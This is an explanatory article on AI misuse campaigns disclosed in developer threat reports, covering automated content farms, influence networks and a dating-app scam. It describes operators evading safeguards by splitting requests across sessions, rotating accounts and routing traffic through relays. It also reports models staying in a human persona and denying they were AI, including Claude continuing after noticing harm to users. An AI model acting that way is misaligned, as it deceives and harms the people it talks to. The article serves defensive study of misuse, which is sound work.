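# Misuse campaigns run through automated AI pipelines, as disclosed in developer threat reports

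## Automated model calls and the reports that disclose their misuse

Large language models are programs that answer text with text, and most people use them through services such as ChatGPT. The companies that make them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), forbid uses such as covert propaganda, fraud and hacking, and publish reports on customers they caught breaking those rules. In many reported cases, a person typed requests into a chat window. In others, a program sent the requests, sometimes on a timer, and the person who set it up looked at the results later.

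A developer is the company that makes and serves a model. An operator is the person or group running a misuse campaign. A call is one request to a model and the model's answer.

### From the chat window to the agent

Suppose an online shop needs descriptions for 400 new products. An employee can paste the details of a saucepan into a chat window, read the reply and copy it onto the shop's website. Each message the employee sends is one call to the model. At two minutes a product, the job takes more than thirteen hours.

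The shop's programmer can shorten this with a script, a small program that reads the product list line by line and sends a call for each line. The employee starts the script once, and it sends all 400 calls. They go through the API, the interface that programs use instead of a chat window. Each call includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to the developer. The key doesn't identify who is using it, so anyone who has it, including someone who stole it, can send calls in that customer's name.

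With a scheduled batch job, nobody has to start the script even once. A timer on the shop's server runs it at two every morning, and the script reads the products that staff added the day before and saves the answers in a folder. The job may still be running a year after the programmer has left.

The script and the batch job are both pipelines, meaning software that sends calls to a model and passes on the answers without a person starting each call. In both, the programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, and the model only supplies the text.

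An agent, by contrast, is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out successive steps itself. The shop gives it a goal (get the new products ready for sale) and access to the stock list, a web browser and the shop's website. The model first returns an instruction to open the stock list. The surrounding software does so and sends the contents back in a second call. The model may then return an instruction to look up a missing measurement on the manufacturer's site, and the loop continues until it returns a message that the work is complete. One saucepan might take two calls and another fifteen. A timer can start an agent just as it can start a script, and one agent can hand parts of a job to others that work at the same time.

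### Where people come in

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a fleet of agents that collected documents on a fixed schedule "with no human in the loop". That phrase could mean that no person started the call, that no person on the operator's side approved a step before the campaign went on, or that no person at the developer reviewed the call.

The answers vary independently, as the shop example shows. If the overnight job keeps running but a manager reads the drafts each morning before they go online, a person approves the results without anyone starting the calls. If a clerk instead clicks a button for each product and the software publishes whatever comes back, a person starts every call but nobody approves the results. An employee of the developer might look at some of these calls because an automated check flagged them. But a clerk could also start every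 call and a manager approve every result for years without anyone at the developer reading any of them.

Real campaigns mix these arrangements. Anthropic traced one influence operation (a covert effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it) to people aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operation's shared agent kept producing content without a user directing each session, but a committee approved material and a chain of correctors and managers checked it. These are decision points, where a human operator must choose or approve something before the campaign continues. Anthropic also described a Russian espionage group that made every targeting decision by hand but used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens and copy files from victims' cloud storage with no person involved. It therefore makes more sense to call individual jobs autonomous or manual than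 to apply either label to a whole campaign of this kind.

Across its hacking cases, Anthropic found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them: which targets to attack, how to make money from the findings, and whether the results were any good. Less human involvement did not mean more damage, and several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Automation instead lowered the cost of each attempt, which made more targets worth attacking.

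A developer's staff tend to review activity late, usually after a classifier flags it. A classifier is an automated model that scores calls or accounts for signs of prohibited use. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more dangerous. Staff then reviewed the matter and opened an investigation, which led them to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform had sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which does not keep the text of calls, and this hid the content of its users' requests from reviewers.

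### What a developer can inspect

The smallest unit of an automated misuse campaign is a single model call, which is also the easiest to make look innocent. Anthropic banned a Russian procurement manager who was sourcing goods for government and defence customers in ways meant to evade European trade controls. His requests consisted of price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and each looked mundane.

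Calls that belong to one conversation or one stretch of work form a session. Reading a whole session provides context that a single call lacks, and operators respond by splitting up the work. When an Iranian operator asked outright for malicious software, Claude refused nine requests out of ten. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards performed less consistently once the operator split the job across later, smaller sessions. Pipelines add another difficulty because a session may provide little context. The shop's 400 calls, for example, have no conversation linking them. An agent's session, by contrast, can run for hours.

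An account gathers everything one customer has sent, so it can reveal repetition that no single session would show. Some influence operators reused the same files of political doctrine, almost word for word, across hundreds of sessions. But an account is a billing arrangement and need not correspond to one operator. A man in Bangladesh who ran a fake-news pipeline rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In another case, Anthropic found that a single account was a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' calls through accounts it controls. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it within days. A stolen key makes it even harder to attribute calls to an operator, because the thief's calls arrive mixed with the rightful owner's.

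Investigators therefore try to link accounts by looking for details they share, such as the network addresses used to log in, or for matches with evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) concerns a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to security companies. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The calls alone could not have established that match. Judging the combined activity of one account, or of a linked group, is called account-level detection.

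Developers usually cannot see what happens to a model's output after it is delivered. The shop's developer knows what the model wrote about the saucepan, but not whether the shop published the text, rewrote it or threw it away. Anthropic writes of influence operations, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." A social media company, by contrast, normally finds an operation only when the posts are already circulating. Anthropic's investigators used open-source research, data from other platforms and press reports to learn what happened after content left Claude.

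A campaign may also run part of its work through a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models. The February 2026 issue describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model. In such cases, perhaps no single developer has a record of all the calls.

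When a model runs as an agent, the result of each step goes back to it as part of the next call, so the record of the session can contain replies from a victim's server as well as the operator's instructions. But the record is only as reliable as the data the operator's software sends to the model. For example, the operators of a commercial election-manipulation platform in Malaysia used Claude to build dashboards that showed millions of views for their fake accounts. Anthropic could not verify the figures because they came from the operators' own tools.

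### Threat reports

A threat report is a developer's public account of misuse it has found and acted against. In-house investigators write it, such as Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team or the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which also tracks hackers who never use Google's models.

These reports are organized by case, and the cases follow a fairly stable pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has headings for the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. Anthropic labels many of the groups it describes with a GTG number (for "Generative Threat Group") and describes the key findings, how the group used Claude, and the company's response. The response is nearly always a ban, followed by new detection rules and an exchange of information with other companies or the authorities. Many cases end with indicators, which are technical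 traces, such as website addresses, that other defenders can search for. Influence cases also get a grade on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, to six.

The reports attribute cases with varying degrees of confidence. Anthropic tied one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates "with high confidence". It assessed with only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was responsible for another operation, which tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

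These reports are a poor basis for statistics. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and states that they are not typical of misuse, so they cannot show what share of misuse runs through automated pipelines. The reports also leave out any operations the developer missed. Outsiders cannot check the evidence about the model calls because it is in the developer's own logs.

Google's reports draw on a wider range of sources. The May 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins. Evidence from a victim's computers can expose a program that calls another developer's model, and Gemini's logs would never show those calls.

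OpenAI was the first of the three developers to publish such a report, in February 2024, on state-affiliated groups. It reported on covert influence operations that May. By June 2025 it was publishing collections of cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten, including comment spam and deceptive job schemes. In 2026 OpenAI added short reports on one or two operations at a time. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* came out on 10 June, the report on the Russian campaign on 25 August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October.

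Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used agents to carry out attacks. The next report, from September 2026, is much broader. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

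Google's series began in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Google Threat Intelligence Group updated it on 5 November with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which included the group's first examples of malware that calls a language model while it runs. A month earlier, OpenAI had described operators who used AI to make their existing work more efficient rather than building new workflows around it. Google published further issues in February, May, September (subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy") and November 2026. In the subtitle of the last, published on 16 November, Google announced that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

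### Which cases count as automated

From here on, a case counts as automated only if the developer states in its report that a program or an agent made the calls. Subtitles don't reliably show who made them, and neither does the word "automated", which authors use for several different things. Cases from the chat window are included for contrast.

The Bangladeshi fake-news operation qualifies because Anthropic describes a custom program that called Claude's API and produced stories in fixed batches. PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware with an API key written into its code, also qualifies because Google Threat Intelligence Group found it sending calls to Gemini, even though Google saw no sign that it could yet break into a victim's device. The same Google report describes a hacker who repeatedly told Gemini that he was taking part in a security competition. Google mentions no program behind those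 requests, so he belongs with the contrast cases.

A high volume of output does not show that software was calling the model. A Kenyan operator had Claude produce political posts in batches of exactly fifty, but Anthropic describes a person supplying the topics, talking points and hashtags over several sessions, and no software making the calls. Automation elsewhere in a campaign is not evidence of automated model calls either. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. That code would automate the handling of social media accounts, not calls to a model.

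The rule considers only who made the calls, so a campaign whose calls were automated counts even if people approved every sentence before publication. If a developer doesn't disclose how the calls were made, the case is placed among the contrasts even if they were automated, so any count made this way will tend to be too low.

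## Content farms and fake commenters in influence operations

Influence operations use content farms to produce articles, posts or videos in bulk, and fake accounts to comment on, like and share them so that people seem to agree with them. Both jobs are repetitive, so operators can automate much of the work.

### A one-person news factory in Bangladesh

The clearest scripted case is the Bangladeshi fake-news operation, which Anthropic labels GTG-54006. A single operator in Gaibandha District invented Bengali-language news stories favouring the Awami League, which has been out of power since the July 2024 uprising. The stories smeared the party's opponents, including the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, the interim government and student protest leaders, as foreign agents or supporters of Taliban-style rule. The operator aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy and wanted them simple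 "so even village people understand". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

The operator's program requested the same package from Claude each time: 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Claude does not make images, so the operator probably used those prompts with another company's model. The text passed through fixed cloud-storage folders as it was turned into audio and video. A second script then scheduled the finished videos on YouTube, a month ahead according to one passage of Anthropic's account and "months in advance" according to another. The operator also planned to feed a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

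Once set up, the operation ran with little human oversight. Anthropic does not disclose whether the operator started each batch by hand or looked at the stories before they entered the queue.

The program would have needed about 100 runs to produce the published totals. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. At 15 headlines and 3 stories a batch, the headlines and stories would each take 100 batches, as would the image prompts. Split evenly over the operator's 29 Claude accounts, 100 runs would be three or four per account.

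The number of calls in a run is not public. The campaign needed about 100 calls if the program asked for the whole package at once, or about 3,300 if it sent a separate call for each of the 33 items. An online shop could send that many in a few nights of writing product descriptions, so volume alone would not have exposed the campaign.

The repetition was more distinctive. Every run asked for the same three things in the same quantities, and the stories attacked the same few opponents. Investigators can see this by comparing accounts, even if each account has sent very little. Anthropic expects the operator to return with new accounts and has built detection around the campaign's behaviour. It also shared indicators with other companies, including the format of the output.

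Closing the Claude accounts stops new batches of videos but does not remove those already queued on YouTube. The videos are queued a month or more ahead, so a channel could keep releasing them for that long after the program's last call to Claude. Anthropic passed its indicators to the platforms that carried the videos, and those platforms would have to clear the queue.

### Networks for hire

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran a much larger network for paying clients and changed the network's politics to suit them. The operation, GTG-54002, had about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms, an X account for each site, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles and spread them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

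The agency had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalists' work. It sometimes slanted one story in opposite political directions for two audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. It also moved stories to unrelated countries and dropped the original context. In every prompt, it asked for the same machine-readable layout, with exact lengths and a set number of links, so software could publish the answers without an employee reformatting them. The case counts as automated because Anthropic describes an automated system, but Anthropic does not mention the API or say whether anyone at the agency read the articles before they went online.

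The agency's 8,913 articles were spread over 70 sites, an average of about 127 per site. Even if the agency published them all within six months, each site averaged less than one article per day, a slow pace for a local newspaper. A visitor to any one site would have had little reason to suspect a content farm. The developer, however, could trace the network to a single account, whereas the Bangladeshi operator had used 29 accounts.

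Timing helped expose the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. The agency had also registered the domains within a ten-week period and hosted them all on shared infrastructure, which let investigators link the sites. This evidence came from the websites, as the model calls alone would not have shown when or where the articles appeared.

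Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the Congo conflict. The network's Congo page was its most popular, and most of the fake personas that followed its X accounts in the first weeks had ties to the country. But only 318 of the articles, fewer than 4 percent, were about Congo, and Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned them.

The operators of the Malaysian election platform, GTG-84005, used Claude to build software and to supply text. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to the platform. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the dashboards that managed about a thousand fake X accounts. They also used Claude to build a system that drew on census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies over race, religion and royalty. Customers could set how many artificial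 views an account received, and one request was for a million for the prime minister's account.

Much of that software could run without Claude once the code was finished, but the platform's fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, still relied on the model. Software collected genuine Malaysian reporting, Claude rewrote it several times, and the site published the result under invented bylines. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, with the source removed.

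Only the article rewriting was clearly done through automated calls to Claude. The refusals show that a person was working with Claude directly on the rest. After Claude identified one of the operators' documents as material for political defamation, they negotiated milder wording and kept building. A ban stops the article rewriting at once, but the fake accounts may keep running on code that Claude has already written.

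Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier influence-for-hire service that used Claude to choose actions as well as write text. Its operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political alignment, for clients in several countries. Claude determined whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. It also wrote the comments, created prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

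Anthropic calls this semi-autonomous orchestration. The operator still set the political aims and kept a separate set of narratives for each client, but no longer had to pick the posts to answer. The developer may learn more from the calls to the model than from the posts. An account that ignores most posts it sees looks more like an ordinary user, but each decision to ignore one can leave a record in the model's logs. A request to choose a reaction for an invented person with assigned political views is also harder to mistake for office work than a request to shorten a news article. Anthropic found the operation with classifiers and with tools that summarize many conversations to find patterns.

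### Bulk comments from ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI has exposed operations that look similar on social media, with many accounts posting variations on one message. In the four cases below, OpenAI describes users with ChatGPT accounts and doesn't mention any program that called its models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users prompted mostly in Russian and generated posts in several languages. Some of these posts appeared under the Rybar name. The main user also generated batches of short English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

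The Philippine comment spam of June 2025 came from ChatGPT accounts connected to a marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc. The users first had the model analyse social media posts about politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, praising President Marcos or criticizing Vice-President Sara Duterte. At least thousands of these comments appeared on TikTok and Facebook. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches that included statistics about the campaign. OpenAI believes the same people tried several times to return after it banned the first accounts.

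Both China-linked groups that OpenAI described in June 2026 prompted ChatGPT in Chinese. One posed as Americans from various backgrounds who blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and often told ChatGPT how many comments to write and how short to make them.

ChatGPT had only a supporting role in the Russian case of August 2026. Operators prompted it in Russian for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel whose "sovereignty" index favoured Russia. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, with some credited to the wrong academics.

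A ChatGPT account does not prove that a person typed every prompt. In a case of suspected job-application fraud in the June 2025 report, OpenAI also refers only to ChatGPT accounts, but it says that looping scripts generated résumés. In February 2026, it likewise listed an API customer separately from the ChatGPT accounts in a romance scam. Since OpenAI reports automation in some cases, the lack of any mention in the four influence cases suggests that people typed the prompts, but does not prove it.

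People can also work in very regular batches. The Kenyan operator (GTG-54004) produced political posts fifty at a time. Many praised the energy secretary, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. In several sessions, Claude delivered the posts in a small interactive panel that let the user copy them all at once, which is convenient for a person but unnecessary for a program. The operator also used the same template to advertise retail brands. A fixed batch size therefore helps link sessions, but it cannot show whether a script or a person made the requests. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender on OpenAI's service.

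### How far the content travelled

*The Breakout Scale*, which Nimmo wrote for the Brookings Institution in 2020, proposed six categories for influence operations that investigators could assign from public evidence as soon as they identified an operation. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform, and a Category Three operation reaches several communities on several platforms. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media amplify its material, and Category Five when celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people do. It belongs in Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

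| Operation | Source of the calls, as disclosed | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi fake news | Custom program | Three |
| French agency's network | Automated rewriting system | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Rewriting pipeline, plus people building software | Two |
| Kenyan political posts | A person | One |
| Rybar content farm | ChatGPT accounts | Three (top end) |
| Philippine comment spam | ChatGPT accounts | Two |
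| China-linked campaigns, June 2026 | ChatGPT accounts | One |
| International Burke Institute | ChatGPT accounts | Three (low end) |

The categories measure where material spread, not how many people saw or believed it. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on multiple channels and accounts across several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond them. The French network published roughly thirty times as many articles as the Bangladeshi program wrote stories, yet it rates lower because its material stayed on its own sites and accounts.

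Most of the content drew little response from real people. The Philippine comments that OpenAI found had at most single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. The operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets on Facebook, but one ABS-CBN News post for which they generated several hundred comments had about 23,000 comments. Engagement figures can also be too high, because fake accounts contribute to them. In another case from June 2025, a probably Chinese network generated 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199.

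One explanation is that Anthropic disrupted the operations early. It can see an operation while its operators are still preparing material, and it reports stopping several before they could build an audience. This is plausible for the Malaysian news site, whose domain dates from 10 May 2026, at most a few months before the ban. It is less convincing for the French network. The agency registered its sites in mid-2025, months before the earliest disruption in Anthropic's report, which was in December of that year. The network had published almost 9,000 articles by the time of the ban, and if they had appealed to many readers, there should have been some visible sign of it.

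Social media companies also cut operations short. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to a status report that the user later asked ChatGPT to polish, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found a few surviving videos on YouTube, none with more than four views.

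Long-running operations have also struggled. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed campaigns that the network-analysis company Graphika and other researchers had documented. They found that AI had made production faster and larger, but quality remained low and reach among real users limited. CopyCop, a Russian operation active since 2023, uses language models to plagiarize and translate news. It set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts received minimal engagement. The French agency that monitors foreign digital interference nevertheless reported that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, so the verdict depends on the measure used. The review also covers only detected campaigns, so it may miss more skilful ones.

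A batch of posts from the Rybar case comes close to an experiment on what attracts viewers. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827. The sample is small and the wording differed, but all six tweets came from the same model and prompt, so the difference in their reach supports OpenAI's view that the posting account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI.

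In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group had created and funded. The station broadcast the content daily, and Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four. People working for Russian state media also used Claude to translate, write and edit copy. At least one piece aired, and a matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views. Anthropic calls these arrangements pipelines, but it describes people feeding material to the model and passing the results to established newsrooms that already had an audience, so they are contrast cases rather than automated pipelines.

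Some small covert operations reached news outlets too. One ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles that appeared on African news sites, many of them under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. It found 53 articles under his name and rated the operation at the low end of Category Four, although the associated Facebook pages had few followers. An operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina received the same rating after regional news sites published some of its articles. Its workers had instructions to make 20 posts a day from each fake account and report their progress daily, which suggests a good deal of manual work.

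The operation with the highest rating used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put this Russian campaign in Latin America in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators also ran a front organization, the Social Research Center, whose published material appears to have come largely from local employees. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that those employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. An Iranian operation in the same disclosure placed almost 100 articles under false names.

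Early disruption probably explains some of the weak results, but poor distribution explains more. Automation makes text easier to produce, but the French and Bangladeshi operators already had more text than they could find readers for. Automation cannot easily provide a radio station, a large following or an editor willing to print an article.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale is less useful for operations that do not seek a large audience, citing the 2025 influence-for-hire service. None of the service's posts went viral, but its operator sought long-term engagement and promoted moderate political views. Anthropic reported that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. This may mean only that the fake accounts reacted to real users' posts, so the figure does not show how many people replied or changed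 their minds.

The Iranian opposition group's shared agent drew on roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his writing style, and the operators used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, these people did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of individuals inside Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, but the danger to someone who confides in such an account does not depend on how many others see the conversation.

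Operators may also be building infrastructure for later use. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' standing in search engines, and likes on X are weak evidence of whether that worked. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the Burke Institute operation's reach as modest but its infrastructure as substantial. Meta found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. The institute issued a heated statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings. About a week after OpenAI announced the bans, the institute's website was still online and publishing.

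## Scams in which a program writes to the victims

Unlike an influence operation, which needs an audience, a scam can make money from one person who keeps replying. OpenAI divides a typical scam into a ping (the first contact), a zing (an appeal to emotion) and a sting (taking the money). In a romance scam, the zing may require someone to answer the victim's messages for weeks.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scams of this kind in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found victims and chatted with them, and the rest managed the business and took the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT, but workers copied text back and forth by hand, and nobody described a program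 that ran a whole relationship. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API calls.

### A dating-app network staffed by Claude

By April 2026, an app studio in China that Anthropic labels GTG-15001 had automated most of the chatting on its dating apps. It used Claude to build more than 20 apps and then to write messages as if from other users, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks that month, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them and about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 messages per persona and 94 per person.

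The apps targeted people in the United States. Users swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas, and they had no way to tell these from real people. Messages and matches used up a quota, and users bought more with coins sold in the app. The app charged victims a little at a time to keep talking, so the studio didn't need anyone to persuade them to make a large payment. In the scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, by contrast, workers handed each victim to a senior specialist, who extracted the money at the end.

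Nobody had to start or approve the personas' replies. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

The real people in the feed were gig workers the studio had recruited by invitation. They did things Claude could not, such as appearing on live video or following a user back on social media. A user who had seen one match on video had some reason to trust the others. The studio paid for each message, call and follow, but the workers wrote little themselves. A small model from another developer proposed three replies, and the one the worker tapped replaced any reply Claude was preparing. The same small model rated faces for attractiveness and checked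 photos and voice recordings, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures.

An experiment by Gressel and colleagues suggests why a studio might prefer a model to a person for chatting with victims. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four). The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The partners also recommended different apps, which may have affected the result.

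The amount of money the dating apps took is unknown. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), noted that Anthropic had not published the losses, the victims' ages or the studio's name, and that no third party had verified the findings. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that romance-scam losses rose 38 percent last year, but that figure covers romance scams in general and doesn't show how much these apps contributed.

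### Why reading every message might not help

The network handled 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 169,000 a day and two a second. In an average half hour, it handled about as many messages as the total number of calls the Bangladeshi fake-news program needed, even on the higher estimate.

Reading every message from this one operation, at 30 seconds each, would take some 19,700 hours, or about 250 people working full time for the two weeks. Reading one message in a hundred would take just under 200 hours, or a week's work for five people. But even reading every message might not reveal a fraud.

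The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. Companion apps openly sell conversations with invented characters. Rauh (2026) quotes store descriptions that offer a "Romantic Partner" or "Virtual Wife", and notes that users can choose a companion's appearance, age and background story. A reviewer of such an app's traffic would therefore expect to find affectionate messages from women who don't exist.

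The dating apps were fraudulent because they sold these conversations as contact with real people. The studio made that claim in its advertising and users paid through the apps, so neither the claim nor the payments had to appear in the calls to Claude. Some conversations probably contained hints, such as a user pressing for a video call to check that a match was real. But a user who knows that a companion is artificial may also ask for a video call as part of the story. The instruction to hide the automation is more suspicious, though a role-play customer might also want a character who never admits to being artificial.

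Claude's behaviour did not expose the operation either, because the model stayed in persona in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Gressel and colleagues had already found the same weakness in models from three developers. They gave an earlier Claude model, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a human persona and asked each model five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

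Automated filters can read far more messages than people can, but they have the same difficulty if they judge one message at a time. Gressel and colleagues created 250 week-long romance-scam dialogues and ran three commonly used filters over every message. A dialogue counted as flagged if any of its messages set off a filter. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged the most dialogues, 18.8 percent, but all of those flags were mistakes, including a friendly tease that it classed as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught none of the romance scams, but flagged 97.6 percent of dialogues in which a scammer posed as a tax official or made similar tax threats.

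The test is limited because a language model wrote the dialogues, the dialogues ended before anyone asked for money, and two of the three filters screen for abusive language rather than fraud. However, the lack of a request for money makes the test more relevant to the dating apps, whose personas did not need to ask for money either.

OpenAI tries to resolve such ambiguity by looking at patterns of behaviour rather than single interactions. With the dating apps, combining the calls would reveal thousands of personas with similar instructions. But a successful, honest companion app could look much the same, so a reviewer would also need to know which app the calls served and how the studio advertised it. The reviewer might then recognise the fraud in minutes.

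The studio made that connection harder by buying access through reseller relays and rotating its accounts. But Anthropic notes that its general enforcement against account abuse, which does not depend on recognizing a romance scam, often catches accounts tied to such networks. Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway accounts and those the studio's employees held directly, but does not disclose what first led investigators to the operation.

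The programming work may have been more revealing than the conversations. Anthropic cites developer documents showing that the studio designed its apps to hide features from Apple's and Google's reviewers, which an honest companion app has no obvious reason to do. Anthropic does not explain where it obtained the documents, but the studio's coding sessions are a likely source, since it built the apps with Claude.

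Another possible clue was in Claude's reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. In a small number of sampled exchanges, Claude identified harm to the user in its reasoning, including when someone had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but continued in persona. A separate program could search the reasoning for such passages and alert staff, even when the reply looks harmless. If one message in 10,000 had such a passage, the program would have sent 236 alerts over the two weeks, though Anthropic does not give the actual rate. Users of honest companion apps also fall ill and confide in their companions, so an alert would justify a closer look at the customer but would not prove fraud.

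### Scams with a person in the conversation

In the other disclosed scams, people did more of the writing, the sending or both.

| Operation | Work done by software | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Dating-app network, 2026 | Wrote and sent the personas' messages; suggested the workers' replies | Chose replies, made video calls, followed users |
| Telegram bot, 2025 | Passed each request to a model and returned the answer | Typed each request and dealt with the victim |
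| Indonesian dating scam, 2026 | Greeted targets as a receptionist; handled part of the later chat | Shared the chat, then pressed victims to pay |
| Fake law firms, 2026 | No automated model calls disclosed | Used ChatGPT to translate and draft messages |
| Cambodian investment scams, 2025 | No automated model calls disclosed | Used ChatGPT for translation, personas and scripts |

The Telegram bot most resembles the dating-app network. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described it as a romance-scam service with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot gave them access to several companies' models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. Other models handled images. A scammer might ask for a compliment to send to a victim, and the bot would return one within seconds. Software relayed every request to a model, but a person had made the request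 and could decide whether to use the answer.

Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher, who could see context that was missing from the calls to Claude. A request for a compliment is unremarkable on its own, but its purpose was clear in the Telegram channel, where members' requests were visible. Frank on Fraud's *Super-AI* (2025) reports that one member asked for a picture to show that he had been in hospital, and others wanted face swaps or translations of tender messages. It put the channel's membership at over 81,000, and Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* later put it at over 131,000. These figures don't conflict with Anthropic's, because members are not necessarily active users.

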